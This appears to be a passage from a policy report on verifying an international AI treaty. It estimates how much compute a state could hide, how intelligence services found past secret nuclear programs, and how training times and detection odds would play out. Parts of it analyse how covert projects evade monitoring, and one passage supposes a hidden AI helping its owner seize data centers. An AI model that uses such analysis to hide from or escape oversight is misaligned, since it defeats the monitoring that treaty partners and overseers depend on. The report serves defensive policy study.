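Embedded auditors would work full time inside the companies most capable of forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. In the MIRI plan, the auditors would come from the United States and China. They would make it much riskier to hide a project inside a known company, and they might notice if senior staff left together for no clear reason, but they could not see anything at an undeclared site.

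A tip would still need confirmation. Under the draft treaty, a state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its own spies.

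### Why spies may matter more

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more valuable (Mulligan 2026, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*). He expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap enough for many countries, so the remaining advantage will come from secrets that only people can supply, such as leaders' intentions and data on computers with no outside connection.

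AI could also flood the other sources with convincing fakes. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten false telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. Eavesdroppers could record every call without knowing which were real, but an insider could tell them. A state could similarly hide a covert AI project among several invented ones.

He thinks AI workers may be unusually open to an approach from intelligence officers. Many worry about the dangers of what they are building, and some care more about those dangers than about which country wins. The officers would have to learn enough about AI to talk to these workers and recognize a valuable remark.

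Mulligan acknowledges that cameras, small drones and face recognition will make it harder to meet a source without being seen, especially in a country that already watches its citizens closely. Mulligan also notes that AI makes it easier for a swindler to invent a job at a secret laboratory and keep the story consistent for years. Under MAIM, a false report of this kind could lead to an attack on an innocent data center.

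Mulligan's case is strongest as a claim about relative value. If other kinds of intelligence become less trustworthy, a good human source is worth more but is no easier to find. He accepts that intelligence from human sources as a whole becomes less valuable as fewer people have access to the secrets. If 20 people and several thousand AI agents ran a covert project, a foreign intelligence service would have only those 20 people to recruit, and their own government would be watching all of them.

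## How often and how late intelligence services have found hidden programs

A secret program that foreign governments discover after ten years may already have achieved its purpose. The prospects of a covert AI project therefore depend on how often intelligence services find hidden programs and how late they usually find them. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because historians can compare declassified intelligence estimates with what governments later admitted or inspectors later found.

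### How accurate the estimates were

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked 199 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of which countries wanted or would seek nuclear weapons. About 78 percent proved correct. The rate was only 49 percent in 1957 and 1958, mainly because analysts wrongly expected countries such as Canada and Italy to pursue the bomb. It was 87 percent from 1960 onward, an improvement that Miller credits to learning from early mistakes. New spy satellites probably weren't the reason, because they photographed few of the countries where the estimates improved, according to the paper's online appendix.

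Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates of other countries' nuclear programs across the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. He doesn't give the number of estimates he counted in the article, so it is hard to know how reliable that ratio is.

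Other studies suggest a smaller imbalance, or the opposite one. Miller's percentages imply that from 1960 to 1966 American analysts missed a country's nuclear ambitions 13 times and raised false alarms eight times. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined 16 countries and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. He also found that estimates tended to follow policy, with warnings about North Korea becoming more severe as relations worsened. The studies count different things: Miller counts judgments about intentions, Bollfrass includes technical progress, and Montgomery counts whole countries. Underestimates are clearly common, but the ten-to-one ratio is less certain.

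Bollfrass's other findings are more relevant to AI. Estimates were worse for large, complex programs and for countries that also produced nuclear energy. They were also worse for programs that relied on imports, even though foreign suppliers should make a program easier to follow. Estimates were better where international inspectors checked a country's open facilities. China has a large commercial AI industry that uses many imported chips, and no inspectors check it. Judging by this record, foreign estimates of China's AI work are likely to be fairly poor.

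### Dimona

In early 1958, Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. It also openly bought a small research reactor from an American company. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes the small reactor as camouflage for the large one.

American agencies took almost three years to recognize Dimona. The official review of this failure, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, found that some agencies had held useful information since April 1958. A report about the site arrived in mid-1959, but analysts discounted it because other claims in it were false.

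In the summer of 1960 an American businessman told diplomats in Tel Aviv about the reactor. That September the American ambassador flew near the site by helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, said it was a textile plant. He recalled in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot.

The decisive source was Henry Gomberg, a University of Michigan nuclear engineer who visited Israel that autumn as a consultant. He concluded from talking to Israeli scientists that they were working on a large secret reactor. In late 1960, British and American military attachés took photographs that plainly show the reactor's dome. On December 8, American intelligence concluded in a formal estimate that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of the site's main purposes. The story reached the press that month.

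Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found Dimona a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. Nobody can test this, but Israel depended on French equipment and Norwegian heavy water.

Other intelligence services did worse at detecting Israel's nuclear program. British surveys of nuclear programs first mentioned Israel in 1961, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. West Germany's foreign intelligence service still had no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons in 1985, and East German spies got much of their information from contacts in the West German government.

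### Iraq

In 1979 American analysts found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was determined to acquire nuclear weapons, though the scale of its program led them to suspect that it was. The Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013) published their report. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly worked on enriching uranium.

Its main method was to separate uranium atoms with large electromagnets, as one of the Oak Ridge plants had done during the Second World War. Other countries had long ago abandoned the method as wasteful. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), electromagnetic plants are far easier to detect than centrifuge plants. Foreign agencies still missed the effort, perhaps because nobody expected a modern state to use such old technology. They did discover and stop some purchases of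 centrifuge parts.

After the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic equipment, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away. They found a larger program than American agencies had believed, though it had not yet made significant amounts of bomb material. In April 1991, a senior defense intelligence official had told Congress that American knowledge of the program was "good at the strategic level". Analysts had correctly judged that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed its main method of making one.

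Twelve years later they made the opposite mistake. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminum tubes, which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought were for centrifuges. Enrichment specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, nonetheless said the tubes were "only really suited" to a nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such program. After the surprise of 1991, analysts no longer found a lack of evidence about Iraq reassuring, which probably contributed to this error.

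### South Africa

In August 1977 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites photographed the site within days, and South Africa came under heavy diplomatic pressure. The next year American analysts reported "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" of a weapons program. They could not tell whether South Africa was able to make highly enriched uranium.

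South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s. The National Research Council puts the program's total workforce at about 1,000, with no more than 300 at any one time. South Africa began dismantling the bombs in July 1990, and President F. W. de Klerk admitted in March 1993 that they had existed.

The IAEA recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from the plant's records. The result matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or about 5 percent. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a first bomb, so even with the government's cooperation, its margin of error was about one weapon. South Africa had made the inspectors' work harder by keeping poor records of waste and other materials that had little value to the weapons program.

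The National Research Council counts South Africa's nuclear weapons program among those the United States detected early. Political scientist Vipin Narang calls South Africa the only state that succeeded in hiding such a program, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*. Both descriptions are fair, because American agencies suspected the program for years but never learned enough to stop it.

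### The programs compared

The table lists these cases with those from earlier sections, and adds China and North Korea because satellites were especially important there. "Firm knowledge" means a foreign government was sure of the program's basic nature. Several dates are approximate.

| Program | Work began | First foreign suspicion | Firm knowledge | Public exposure | Source that mattered most |
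|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1941 | Early 1940s | August 1945 | Spies inside the project |
| Soviet bomb | 1943 | 1945 | 1948 | September 1949 | Many small clues, then radioactive dust |
| China's bomb | 1955 | By 1960 | 1964 | October 1964 | Aircraft and satellites |
| Dimona | 1958 | 1958, from leads that analysts missed | December 1960 | December 1960 | A visiting scientist |
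| South Africa | 1970s | By 1977 | 1993 | March 1993 | The government's admission |
| Biopreparat | 1974 | 1979 | 1989 | 1992 | A defector |
| Iraq | 1970s | Late 1970s | 1991 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors |
| North Korea's plutonium | About 1980 | Early 1980s | 1992 | 1989 | Satellites, then inspectors' samples |
| Natanz | 1985 | By 1995 | 2003 | August 2002 | Disputed |
| Fordow | By 2007 | Secret | By 2009 | September 2009 | Secret |
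| Al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2001 | 2007 | September 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |

People with inside knowledge were the most important source on the Manhattan Project, Dimona, Biopreparat and Iraq. Aerial and satellite photographs were most important for China and North Korea, which built large reactors or enrichment plants that analysts knew how to recognize. But the photographs did not reliably show how far a program had progressed. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first test, but expected it to need three more years to start working. In South Africa, satellites revealed the test site but not the bombs.

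The Soviet bomb fits neither pattern. Lehman's *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy, 1940-1964* (2016) describes how a secret Air Force unit used fallout samples to estimate Soviet plutonium stocks. The samples supplied most of the hard data for about a decade. But fallout could confirm a bomb only after a test, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb much earlier than most officials expected. General Groves had predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

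The public record probably understates the value of intercepted communications, which governments tend to keep secret, and may overstate the value of defectors, who write memoirs. It still suggests that satellites work best when a building's shape reveals its purpose. A data center's shape doesn't, so human sources would probably matter more. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers leave much physical trace, and it needs relatively few chips.

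The median gap between suspicion and firm knowledge is about eight years, leaving out the Manhattan Project, which Soviet agents reported from the start, and Fordow, where the date of first suspicion is secret. If the chance of discovery were the same every year, it would be about 8 percent a year, roughly 20 percent over the two and a half years that a state might need to build a data center and train a model, and 2 percent during a 90-day training run. The real chance may be much higher for a large data center, which uses far more power than a centrifuge plant. But a state that finished in three years would be faster than foreign agencies were in most of these cases.

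### Programs that nobody found

Every program in the table eventually became public. A program that a state hid, ended and never disclosed would not appear in the table or in any of the studies. The National Research Council reports that American agencies noticed foreign nuclear weapons programs fairly early "in every known case", which excludes any program that is still unknown.

In *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of Narang's book, Switzer (2024) says ten states tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded. That is a failure rate of 90 percent. If three more states had succeeded without anyone learning of it, the rate would be 9 out of 13, or 69 percent.

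Probably few states have had nuclear weapons programs that were never discovered. A bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy suspects it exists, and a dismantled program leaves behind uranium and former staff. Germ weapons and AI programs leave less evidence. A state could use a secret model for years to write software or break into foreign networks without revealing that it had trained one. Undiscovered programs may therefore be a bigger problem for predictions about AI than for the nuclear record.

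South Africa could easily have been missing from the list of confirmed cases. If its government had not disclosed its nuclear weapons program in 1993, researchers might still list the country as only suspected of seeking the bomb. Syria's hidden fuel plant did stay out of the record for 19 years after the bombing of al-Kibar.

There is also a bias in the other direction because, as Bollfrass points out, official inquiries and journalists study intelligence failures much more than routine successes. This makes agencies look worse than they are, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many programs they never found.

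In 2005 the National Research Council judged that a secret nuclear weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection". Syria was already building its al-Kibar reactor at the time. American agencies identified the reactor only shortly before it could begin operating, which was hardly early.

### Suspicion, confidence and proof

Suspicion gives a government a reason to look more closely. Confidence means its analysts think the suspicion is probably right. To act, the government usually needs proof that will also persuade allies, legislators or a treaty council, and that it can share without exposing its source. A state hiding a program can gain years at each stage.

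Analysts' certainty is not a reliable sign that they are right. In 1957 and 1958, American analysts in Miller's sample expressed complete certainty that something was true or would happen 14 times, and were right six times. From 1960 to 1966, they were right 29 times out of 31. Policymakers could not have known at the time how reliable the analysts' certainty was. In a study of about 2,000 national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that overconfidence is still a problem.

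Israel benefited from these gaps both before and after Dimona was discovered. In December 1960, an American intelligence committee correctly stated that the site would include a plutonium separation plant and that the project was for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that all known later reports treated the separation plant as an open question until the late 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, the committee had not explained its reasoning, which would have made its conclusion hard to defend when others had doubts.

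American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969, but Israel kept them out of most of the important areas. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel might be six to eight weeks from a bomb. State Department analysts could neither prove nor disprove this, and asked the next visitors to investigate.

A cover story need not last long, because a new one can replace it when it fails. When Americans asked about Dimona in 1960, a French official "stated flatly" that his agency was not helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor, which was literally true because Dimona was not designed to generate power. After the story that Dimona was a textile plant failed, Israel said the reactor was for peaceful research and development. American officials were angry in private but cautious in public, partly because Israel was a friendly country and President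 Eisenhower had only weeks left in office.

The United States went to war in Iraq confident, but without proof, that the country had hidden weapons programs. That experience made it harder to decide whether to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor. President George W. Bush later wrote that he declined because his agencies would not say that the reactor was part of a weapons program. Israel had much the same evidence and bombed it. Under MAIM, a state with a covert AI project would similarly have to guess how much evidence its most nervous rival would need before acting.

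The National Research Council argues that a right to inspect suspicious sites would help turn suspicion into proof. A government could protect a secret source by using commercial satellite images to justify the inspection, and other states would see a refusal as an admission of guilt. Syria's refusal after 2008 did look like an admission of guilt, but the government faced few consequences.

### Whether technology favors hiding or finding

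Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear weapons program and those that help others find it. The hiding technologies include 3D printing, simulation software and AI models that can replace some human experts. The detection technologies include heat-sensing satellites and software that searches images and trade records.

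They give hiding a score of 20 today and finding a score of 50. The hiding score rises smoothly because companies keep improving the technology for commercial reasons. The finding score rises in occasional steps because governments tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained wider inspection rights after the discovery of Iraq's secret program.

The model is based on an assumed average of one secret attempt to build a bomb every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. In the slowest scenario, hiding overtakes finding after about 6.3 years. About 90 percent of attempts escape detection during the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, so the expected number of undetected programs is 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.17, and the chance of at least one in the decade is 16 percent. If AI's contribution to hiding doubles every seven months, hiding overtakes finding after about one year,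 the expected number rises to 0.40, and the chance of at least one rises to 33 percent.

Three large, early improvements in detection would cut the risk to almost nothing in the slow scenario, but only from 40 to 39 percent in the fast one. The risk would be much higher if better hiding led more states to try hiding a program. In the fast scenario without the improvements, the chance of at least one undetected program would then be 76 percent.

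Allison and Herzog chose the scores behind these percentages themselves and describe the model as an aid to thinking, so the percentages are not forecasts. Their formula also makes detection almost certain at the start, which is hard to reconcile with South Africa's success or the late discovery of al-Kibar.

The history behind Allison and Herzog's model is more convincing than its numbers. Commercial technology improves every year, while detection has often improved only after an embarrassing surprise. Chip companies and AI developers are already making AI projects easier to hide by producing more efficient chips and better ways to train across distant sites, and they have good business reasons to continue. Tamper-proof chip logs and mandatory location checks have no comparable market, so they probably won't be adopted until governments require them. In the model, when hiding improves quickly,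 introducing a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size.

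## How much computing power could stay hidden, and what it could achieve

In the historical cases, about eight years typically passed between first suspicion and firm knowledge. How much a covert AI project could achieve in that time, or even in one year, depends on how many chips it has. Published estimates of how much compute a state could hide range from 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) to nearly 3 million, and writers who agree on the amount may still disagree about what a project could do with it.

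### The published estimates

The most detailed estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can monitor, and put off superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project presents this plan, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The forecasters estimated with 80 percent confidence that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. Their median estimate was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), before accounting for detection in later years.

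These are percentages of a much larger stock than exists today. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75 percent). In one branch of the scenario, China builds a covert project under a hydroelectric dam, and the forecasters gave it only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent.

A researcher at MIRI made a lower personal guess, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e might escape monitoring under the institute's draft treaty. Owners might hide chips before the treaty begins, or someone might modify and pool large numbers of gaming chips. The researcher says that nobody knows the true figure.

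Koopmanschap and Barten started from ownership records instead. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, they could link 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

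| Estimate | Hidden compute | Share of world AI compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | 10,000–500,000 H100e | Not stated | Some chips escape a treaty with strong monitoring |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | At most about 1 million chips | 5% of 20.2 million | Hidden chips have no traceable owner |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% of 200 million | China starts a year early, and the United States enforces its rules competently |
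| AI Futures Project, covert branch | 500,000 H100e | 0.25% of 200 million | One project in the story |

The million chips and the 1.5 million H100e look alike but belong to very different worlds. If a state could hide 0.75 percent of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, it would have about 150,000. (They count chips rather than H100e, but Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the difference in units probably matters little.)

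The upper bound is also less firm than it sounds, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal what the owner does with it. A state that ran its project inside a large company would be using chips that count as traced. Nvidia could not find all of Megaspeed's processors, even though Megaspeed was a known importer.

The low percentages in *AI 2040* depend on American enforcement becoming much better than it has been. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up about 3 percent of the world's compute, twice the top of the *AI 2040* range. Even if Beijing never gathered those chips into one project, a treaty's inspectors would still have to find them all.

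Inspectors would also have to estimate hidden compute by subtracting the chips they had found from an uncertain total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that estimates of China's compute vary widely, and argues that Washington needs a way to see how cloud companies there use it. If the total is about 2 million H100e, a 10 percent error would be 200,000 H100e, enough for 20 projects the size of the opening example.

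The hidden stock of AI chips would probably be largest on the day a treaty began. New chips come from a few factories, so a covert project could add little once inspectors were counting the output. A state that meant to cheat would therefore divert its chips during negotiations. A register of chip locations would be most useful if governments set it up before serious talks started.

### How long a training run would take

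At 40 percent of their top speed, as in the opening example, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about 290 days. With ten times as many chips, it would take 29 days.

| Hidden compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
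| 1.5 million H100e | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

These times assume that all the chips work on one run without long interruptions. A project spread across many small sites would be slower. A project with 1.5 million chips would more likely divide them among many experiments than finish a single run in two days.

How worrying a hidden cluster's training times are depends on the limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set limits on training. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, another proposal would ban those above 10^25, and two would allow licensed runs up to 10^27. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could exceed MIRI's limit in three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

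In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Until then, outsiders had to rely on estimates, which he said were typically too high. A state with 100,000 hidden H100e could therefore have matched the training compute of any of those models in under a month. A ban on training runs of 10^27 operations or more would not have stopped Anthropic from training them.

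Even so, 10,000 hidden chips may not have been enough to produce Claude. A developer reaches a successful training run only after many experiments, some of which fail, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A covert team could skip some of those experiments by copying published methods or stealing unpublished ones. Outsiders can't easily judge how many it could skip, because companies rarely say how they divide their chips between experiments and final runs.

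### The chance of escaping every search

A covert project has to escape several kinds of search at once. Suppose investigators count chips, examine satellite images and power use, intercept communications, and recruit human sources, and each method has a 50 percent chance of exposing the project. If the methods fail independently, the chance of escaping all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that don't depend on one another.

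Now suppose that half of all covert projects are careful and half are careless. Each method catches 20 percent of the careful ones and 80 percent of the careless ones, so it still catches half of the total. A careless project almost never escapes all four methods, but a careful one does 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), so a treaty partner should worry most about the careful projects. Overall, about 21 percent of projects escape, more than three times as many as before, although each method is as effective as it was.

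In practice, detection methods would probably fail together quite often. Strict counterintelligence would hinder spies, hackers and whistleblowers alike. Satellite analysts also do much better when somebody has told them where to look, as at al-Kibar, so a state that silenced its insiders would weaken the satellite search too.

The longer the project runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. At the very rough discovery rate of 8 percent a year that the historical record suggested, it would have only a 43 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. A participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario thought exposure more likely, and put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent. If spread over ten years, that would be only about 11 percent a year.

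The amount of hidden compute affects the chance of detection as well as what the project can do. If a state with 100,000 hidden chips needs only a month of computing, it may finish before anyone looks, but if it needs a decade, it will probably be caught.

### Whether a small share is enough

In *AI 2040*, companies reach superintelligence in about 2030 or 2031 if there is no deal. One reader worked out from the dates in the covert branch that the hidden project would match the best human experts only around 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later. The reader was baffled that a project with access to everyone else's published research would take over ten years to do what would otherwise have taken about one.

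The forecasters replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it. In their scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e in 2029 would be doing AI research and development, so the project's 500,000 would be one two-hundredth of the research total. If research speed were proportional to compute, a year's progress would take the project 200 years. That is too pessimistic, since extra chips bring diminishing returns. If speed rose with the square root of compute, the same progress would take about 14 years, close to the scenario's answer. If it rose with the fourth root, it would take less than four. The forecasters used a more elaborate model, but the results of any such model depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

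Developing a superintelligence might also take more compute than a hidden cluster could provide. In *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop its most advanced system, according to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. That would take more than six years with 500,000 H100e and more than 300 years with 10,000. However, the figure comes from a story, and it may be too high if outsiders have overestimated the compute behind real models.

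According to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his team expects that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. He also thinks Chinese developers largely follow American advances, so slowing the American companies would slow China too. If both points are right, a hidden project with less than 1 percent of the world's compute would fall further behind every year, and the state would take a large risk for a worse model than its rivals used openly.

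That argument is convincing about a race, but some dangers don't depend on who is ahead. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere. A hidden project aiming for a fixed level of ability only has to reach it before someone finds the project. Better models would help defenders prepare for the threat, but only once they knew what to prepare for.

### Better algorithms and public models

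The main objection to judging a project by its share of compute is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, rather than more chips, have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. For a project with 10,000 H100e, training time would fall from 290 days to 48, and then to eight.

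Plan A would slow this progress through regulation, but it would also make companies publish their AI research, which a covert project could then read. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. The scenario acknowledges that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

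They propose that most progress come from adding chips to the monitored data centers, because a hidden project cannot copy chips. They would also have regulators steer companies toward discoveries that don't spread easily, such as a huge library of training tasks or software fitted to particular hardware, rather than those that do, such as a new model design. This is sensible but limited, because researchers can't choose in advance which of their ideas will turn out to be simple enough to spread easily.

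It is unclear how many new ideas a small project could use. Another participant in the scenario discussion claimed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Yet about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than one server to develop. Both could be true if most ideas take little computing power to discover, but most of the gain comes from a few that help only in very large runs.

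The worst case for a treaty would be a sudden breakthrough to a design that works with far less than frontier compute. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such designs have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a period when researchers could usually get better results by using more chips. Researchers without that option, whether because of a treaty or because they worked on a covert team, would have a much stronger reason to look for designs that need few chips.

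A covert project could also start from a model that someone else had trained. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. By December 2026 the best model with public weights was about three months behind the best commercial ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A state that downloaded that model would get the benefit of the original training for free and could use its own chips to improve it.

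Those improvements can take very little compute. MIRI's draft treaty would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. A hundred H100s, which would fit in one shipping container, could do that much computation in 29 days. That might be enough to make a model considerably better at one task, such as finding flaws in software, but it would be unlikely to close a gap in general ability with a company using thousands of times as many chips. Publishing research adds to the risk, because new methods might greatly increase the danger from models that people have already downloaded, and no government can recall those copies.

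### How advanced AI is when the hiding begins

Hidden chips become more valuable as AI systems get better at research. A model performs about two operations per parameter to generate one token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 running at 10 percent of its top speed could generate 500 tokens a second, and 10,000 H100s could generate 5 million. That is enough to run 100,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than a person types.

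Today those 100,000 copies could not do the work of 100,000 engineers, since AI agents still fail at many research tasks. If later models could do the whole job, the same 10,000 chips would provide a larger research staff than the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. The project would still need some of the chips for experiments, so it could not use all 10,000 to run AI researchers. Even so, a stock of chips that is fairly harmless one year could be a serious threat a few years later without growing.

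For this reason, one of the scenario's authors would worry much more about covert projects if a deal came after AI systems had taken over most coding. The deal in *AI 2040* takes effect about a year before that point, and the author would prefer an earlier start. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, governments have about two years left to reach an agreement while a small hidden cluster would still depend mostly on human researchers.

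### When everyone else has stopped

A small hidden project gains a larger advantage if other projects stop advancing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the authors argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing, but might bring a great deal under a complete shutdown of AI development. In the author's hypothetical, talks about a safe restart are still going on in 2040. A hidden project has improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. With a hundredfold improvement, its 100,000 chips would do the work of 10 million chips using 2030 methods.

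The participant who had put the chance of exposure above 70 percent wanted governments to go further than a shutdown and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A covert project would then have trouble replacing its chips as they failed and using the AI it built. A very capable AI would need robots, factories or weapons to give its owner control over other countries, and in a world without advanced computing or robotics, outsiders would probably notice someone building them. Under Plan A, by contrast, the hidden AI could help its owner seize some of the enormous legal data centers and use their chips, along with existing robots.

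This is a good argument against a small project conquering the world, but it applies less to narrower aims. A state could use a secret model for hacking or disinformation without building any factories. Even a model that wasn't the world's best might be enough if the targets had not prepared for its abilities. A shutdown would make such a model more valuable, because the targets would have no recent AI of their own to help them find and fix weaknesses.

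### Chips wear out while methods improve

A covert project that could not buy new chips would slowly lose the ones it had. IFP found that earlier generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for roughly four years. But companies retire chips mainly because better ones are available, while a covert project would keep using old chips until they broke. The MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

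If 10 percent of its chips failed each year, a project that started with 500,000 H100e would have about 174,000 left after ten years. If its algorithms became only ten times as efficient in that time, the remaining chips could still do about three and a half times as much as the full stock could at the start. Chip failures would slow the project but not stop it, unless algorithmic progress had also almost stopped.

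People might reduce the hidden stock faster than breakdowns would. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion expects hidden chips to become harder to keep over time. New leaders may disapprove of the project, employees may talk, managers may be tempted to sell chips to a government that is buying them back, and foreign agencies will keep collecting evidence. The scenario also predicts that reliable lie detectors and better inspection technology will allow very high confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, so today's negotiators can't count on them.

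How long a pause stays safe depends on whether inspectors improve faster than algorithms do. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the Plan A scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario's forecasters think a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. He adds that once universities can train a dangerous AI on their own equipment, no agreement between states that distrust each other will work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect that as the required compute falls, searching for hidden sites will fail first, while counting new chips and monitoring known ones should keep working longer.

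During a long pause, governments would also lose track of what a hidden project could have achieved. The MIRI researcher discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they thought a cheat might have. They would learn from it roughly how far the cheat could have got, but it might also produce the dangerous AI that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and the researcher is unsure whether it would be wise. The authorities would first have to choose how many chips to give it, and published estimates range from 10,000 to 2.8 million.
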